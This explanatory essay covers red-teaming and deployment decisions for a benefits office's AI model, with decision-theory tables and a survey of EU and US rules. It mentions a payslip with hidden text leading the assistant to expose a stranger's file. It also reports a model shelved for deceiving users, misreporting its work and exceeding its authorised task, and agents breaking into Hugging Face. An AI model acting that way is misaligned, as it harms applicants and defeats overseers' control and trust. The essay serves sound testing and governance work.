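The benefits office's realistic challengers are its own staff, a security contractor, another city's benefits office and the people who apply for help. METR is unlikely to be interested, and offering the public a bounty for breaking into real case files would be reckless.

The contractor can run the attacks for Claim A and should report to both the director and the IT manager who defends that claim. Caseworkers from the other city could check the draft letters for Claim B in exchange for the same favour later. They know benefit rules well and have no stake in the project, though they may share the profession's blind spots.

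Applicants know things that none of these people do. They may notice that a letter states the right entitlement, and so counts as correct under Claim B, but is worded in a way that could lead a reader to miss the appeal deadline. Someone who has fled a violent partner can explain that a street name alone would be enough to find her, even if the test counted only full addresses as leaks. People who live on benefits know how long they can manage on too little money, which should affect how serious the office considers a wrong letter.

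In *STAR*, Weidinger and colleagues tested language models and found some evidence for this kind of expertise. Raters from the demographic groups that the conversations concerned were more sensitive to harm than other raters. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a Microsoft alliance that brings in universities and regional experts. This widens the range of knowledge, but regional experts are not the people waiting for a payment.

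A dozen applicants are too few to measure an error rate, and the people who struggle most with official letters are the least likely to volunteer. Welfare advisers can partly make up for this because they see the letters that other people couldn't understand. Applicants are also even less independent than METR, since they depend on the office for their rent. The office could ask a local advice charity to run the sessions and pass on what participants said without naming them. The charity should pay participants for their time, after checking that the payment won't reduce their benefits.

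## How should the results affect the decision to deploy?

Suppose a new team attacks the benefits office's assistant for a week and obtains a stranger's file on the sixth day. The lawyer wants to cancel the project. The IT manager thinks one file is a good result after six days of expert effort and wants to launch on time. They agree about what happened but not about how the office should respond, so studying the attack further won't settle the argument. The office should have decided before the attack began what it would do after such a result.

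The office's claims register states what counts as a failure, but not what follows from one. The director could add the consequences in advance:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Any team obtains another person's file | Stop. No launch until the office has removed the cause and new teams have failed to break in |
| Too few teams exploit the planted fault in the control copy | Delay. The test doesn't count, and the office repeats it |
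| The upper bound on wrong letters is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 200 | Restrict. Launch for one simple benefit, with a second person checking every letter |
| The upper bound on wrong letters is above 1 in 200 | Stop |
| Caseworkers may be catching fewer than 80% of wrong letters | Restrict. Two caseworkers read each letter until a new trial passes |
| The new version may resist attack no better than the old one | Launch can go ahead, but the office chooses the version on other grounds |

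Kaur wants developers to register their decision criteria publicly before they decide whether to deploy. Even published criteria can change between decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework and stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to the change. A developer may have good reasons to revise its criteria, but the revision should apply to the next decision, not to one already under way.

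### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Some results are less clear-cut than a leaked file. If every team fails, the office still has to decide whether enough teams have tried, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Let P be the probability, after the tests, that the assistant is unsafe. Deploying an unsafe assistant has one cost, and needlessly delaying an acceptable one has another, usually smaller. On average, deploying costs P × (cost of unsafe deployment), and waiting costs (1 − P) × (cost of needless delay). Deploying is the better choice when the first is no larger than the second. If L is the cost of an unsafe deployment divided by the cost of a needless delay, this condition becomes

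P / (1 − P) ≤ 1/L

The left side is the odds that the assistant is unsafe. These are the odds before the tests multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the office should deploy only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

Kaur works through the case of a regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as costly as a delay and starts from even odds. The required ratio is then 1/100. In other words, the tests must cut the odds a hundredfold, which leaves a probability of just under 1% that the system is unsafe. Other starting points give very different requirements:

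| L | Prior probability of 10% that the system is unsafe | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cut the odds by a factor of 1.1 | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 11 | 100 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Each claim can have its own L. The office might set L at 10 for Claim B because it can repay a family that received too little. If it started from even odds, it would then need evidence that cut the odds against the claim by a factor of 10. Its 3,000 clean letters would cut them by a factor of only 4.5, even if the letters were independent and the office would accept an error rate of 1 in 2,000.

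### Applying the rule to Claim A

A leaked address is much harder to put right, so suppose L is 100 for Claim A and the office starts from even odds. The five failed campaigns seemed to cut the odds by a factor of about 1,800, but the factor is only about 3 if we cautiously use the lower end of the interval for the control teams' success rate.

The office could send more teams against the real assistant, more against the control, or both. The table gives the cautious factor for each choice, assuming that four-fifths of the control teams keep succeeding, that every team keeps failing against the real assistant, and that 10% of campaigns would succeed against an acceptable system.

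| Next step | Cautious factor |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3 |
| Five more campaigns against the real assistant | 10 |
| Five more campaigns against the control | 11 |
| Five more of each | About 120 |

The control runs are the quickest next step. They add slightly more evidence than the same number of runs on the real assistant, and most end early because a team can stop once it has a file, while a team that fails against the real assistant uses its whole week. But the office shouldn't rely on control runs alone. With only five campaigns against the real assistant, it would need about 40 control runs, with 32 successes, to reach a factor of 100.

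If the office switches to a control with one planted fault, as its register requires, it can't count the five old runs and needs ten new ones. The assumption that 10% of campaigns would succeed against an acceptable system matters even more. If the rate is 30%, the factor in the last row drops from about 120 to 10. Nobody has measured this rate, so the director should see both factors.

### Where the rule breaks down

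The rule requires a prior probability, and people may disagree about it. If the project manager thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant is unsafe, and the local advice charity thinks there is a 50% chance, then with L at 100 the manager needs a fivefold cut in the odds and the charity needs a hundredfold cut. A test result that cuts the odds by a factor of 11 would be enough for the manager but not for the charity, though neither has made an arithmetic error. Someone whose prior is below about 1% needs no evidence. Testing could therefore become unnecessary if the most confident person sets the prior, and that person is often the one who proposed the project.

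Publishing the likelihood ratio helps, because people with different priors can each use it to update their own. But the director still has to decide before the test whose prior the office will use, and she shouldn't leave that choice to the proposer.

L is open to the same kind of dispute, with more at stake. The director might honestly set L at 10 because, for her, a delay means an awkward meeting with the mayor and a leak means a week of bad press. A woman hiding from a violent former partner would set it far higher, but she has no part in the decision. Even if the office counted the harm to everyone, the rule would add those harms together, so slightly faster letters for thousands of people could outweigh the safety of one. Many people would reject that trade whatever the total. The office could agree with applicants, through the charity, on a fixed limit for the chance of a leak, and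 use the rule only for choices within that limit.

The rule also compares only deploying and waiting, and leaves out the option of learning more first. This is a serious omission when the harm is irreversible. The office can't launch and learn from experience, because it can't undo a leak. Suppose the odds that the assistant is unsafe are down to 1 to 150, so that with L at 100 the rule favours deployment. If a needless delay counts as a loss of 1, deploying now has an expected loss of about 0.66. A further test that adds a loss of 0.2 and catches four out of five unsafe assistants would bring the expected total down to about 0.33, or a little over 0.4 if it also wrongly held back one acceptable assistant in ten. Testing first is better, even though the odds already meet the office's threshold for deployment.

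### Fixing a finding is not fixing its cause

"Fix" is the easiest to get wrong of the decisions the office can record on a finding. If a payslip with hidden text exposed the stranger's file, the IT manager could block that payslip or filter for its phrases, and somebody could mark the finding as closed once the test document stopped working. But the assistant can still open any file in the building, so the next attacker only has to write different phrases. Limiting the software to the applicant's own file removes the cause. If that cause has a deeper one, such as a contract with no mention of file limits, the next system the office buys will probably have the same fault.

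The office can check for this by replaying the old attack and then letting people invent new ones. OpenAI says it retested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran new automated attacks with its latest tools. The new attacks reveal more about the underlying weakness, although a company's own tools may miss the same problems its staff miss.

Repairs can also undermine other results. A strict filter might discard genuine payslips, and the assistant would then calculate entitlements from incomplete files. The office should retest Claim B after a repair made for Claim A.

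### Who may accept the risk that remains?

Only someone who could stop the deployment can really decide to accept a risk. That excludes the red team, which would also have to defend its own decision at the next review. The project manager is a poor choice too, because their job depends on launching the system. Similarly, the 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* from NIST, the US standards agency, makes an organisation's executives responsible for decisions about risk and calls on them to document the risks that remain for buyers and users.

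At the benefits office, the director can accept risks that the office itself bears, such as slow drafting or bad publicity. She has a much weaker claim to accept a risk to someone else's physical safety, and she can't waive a privacy law. The city council is better placed to decide whether to accept a safety risk because it answers to voters, though it should hear from applicants before it votes.

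A useful record of an accepted risk describes the risk, who bears it, the reasons for accepting it, and the date or event that reopens the question. Somebody also has to review all the accepted risks together, even though each decision may have looked reasonable by itself. If the director accepts ten independent risks in a year, each with a 2% chance of serious harm, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them causes such harm.

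### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from internal tests. It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, to do complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, didn't always disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user.

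These are sensible reasons to stop this particular product. A user who hands over a long task relies on the model's account of what it did, so false reports would hide its other mistakes.

The case shows that test results can stop a launch, but outsiders don't have the scores or the threshold, and they can't tell whether OpenAI set the threshold beforehand. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the report didn't name. The decision also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the company halted some training, so the same scores might not have stopped a launch in May.

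Waiting also had relatively minor drawbacks for OpenAI. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 range the week before and expected to release more soon. L is higher when the drawbacks of delay are minor, so OpenAI could reasonably demand stronger evidence than a company with only one product to sell. However, the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome.

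Jain also said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for shipping a model to users, and that it wants development inside the company to be safe too. A different bar for internal use is defensible when a model only answers questions, but harder to defend when it exceeds its authority. Such a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Internal use is also a deployment, so it needs its own criteria.

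### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty to red-team. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable ones) must evaluate their models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. Article 55 has no rule for which test results should prevent a release.

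A code of practice from July 2025 goes further. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and commit not to proceed if a model exceeds it. They also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless they can't find anyone qualified or can show that the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publish summaries where needed to manage the risks.

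The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Regulators are therefore asking questions, but this doesn't mean they have a standard for judging the answers.

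One new rule comes close to a legal stopping criterion. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider may not market a system intended for other purposes if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes and the safeguards don't reliably prevent it. A finding that testers can reproduce could therefore help show that the product is illegal to sell. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report, so ignoring a finding carries a legal risk.

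### What American rules require

The United States has no comparable federal statute. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026, but it is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any issues found.

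That is a fairly strong promise about responding to findings, but the outside auditor checks only whether the controls work "as intended", not whether they are good enough for the model to be released. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. None of the four layers involves publishing anything, and some official expectations are also private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that the government was not publishing its framework for the most advanced models.

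NIST's framework is also voluntary. It recommends testing a system before deployment with assessors who didn't build it, then deciding explicitly whether to go ahead. By design, it doesn't specify how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

States have gone further on publication. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must follow their own framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside tester.

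| | Testing | Outside review | Publication | Response to findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required | Not required | Not required | Reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Committed | Committed, with exceptions | Summaries where needed | Don't proceed above the accepted level of risk |
| NIST framework (voluntary) | Recommended | Recommended, though colleagues from other teams can do it | Not required | Decide whether to proceed, and document remaining risks |
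| California | The developer chooses its own methods | Disclose any use of it | Required | Follow the published framework and report critical incidents |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California | Required | Similar, with faster reporting |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Monitoring and controls | Committed | None in the four layers | A board committee makes sure of fixes |

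The American half of this table may soon change. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. The other sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that Trahan hasn't released the full text. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law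 as uncertain under a Republican president.

Nearly all of these rules concern companies that build the largest models, and the benefits office only buys one. Colorado weakened its rules for organisations that use AI in May 2026, when it replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

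A European office would face more requirements under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, and an assistant that drafts entitlement decisions would probably count. From 2 December 2027, providers of such systems must test them before use against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers have defined in advance, and must judge any remaining risk acceptable. The Act doesn't set the thresholds, so the office should ask the provider for them before signing the contract.
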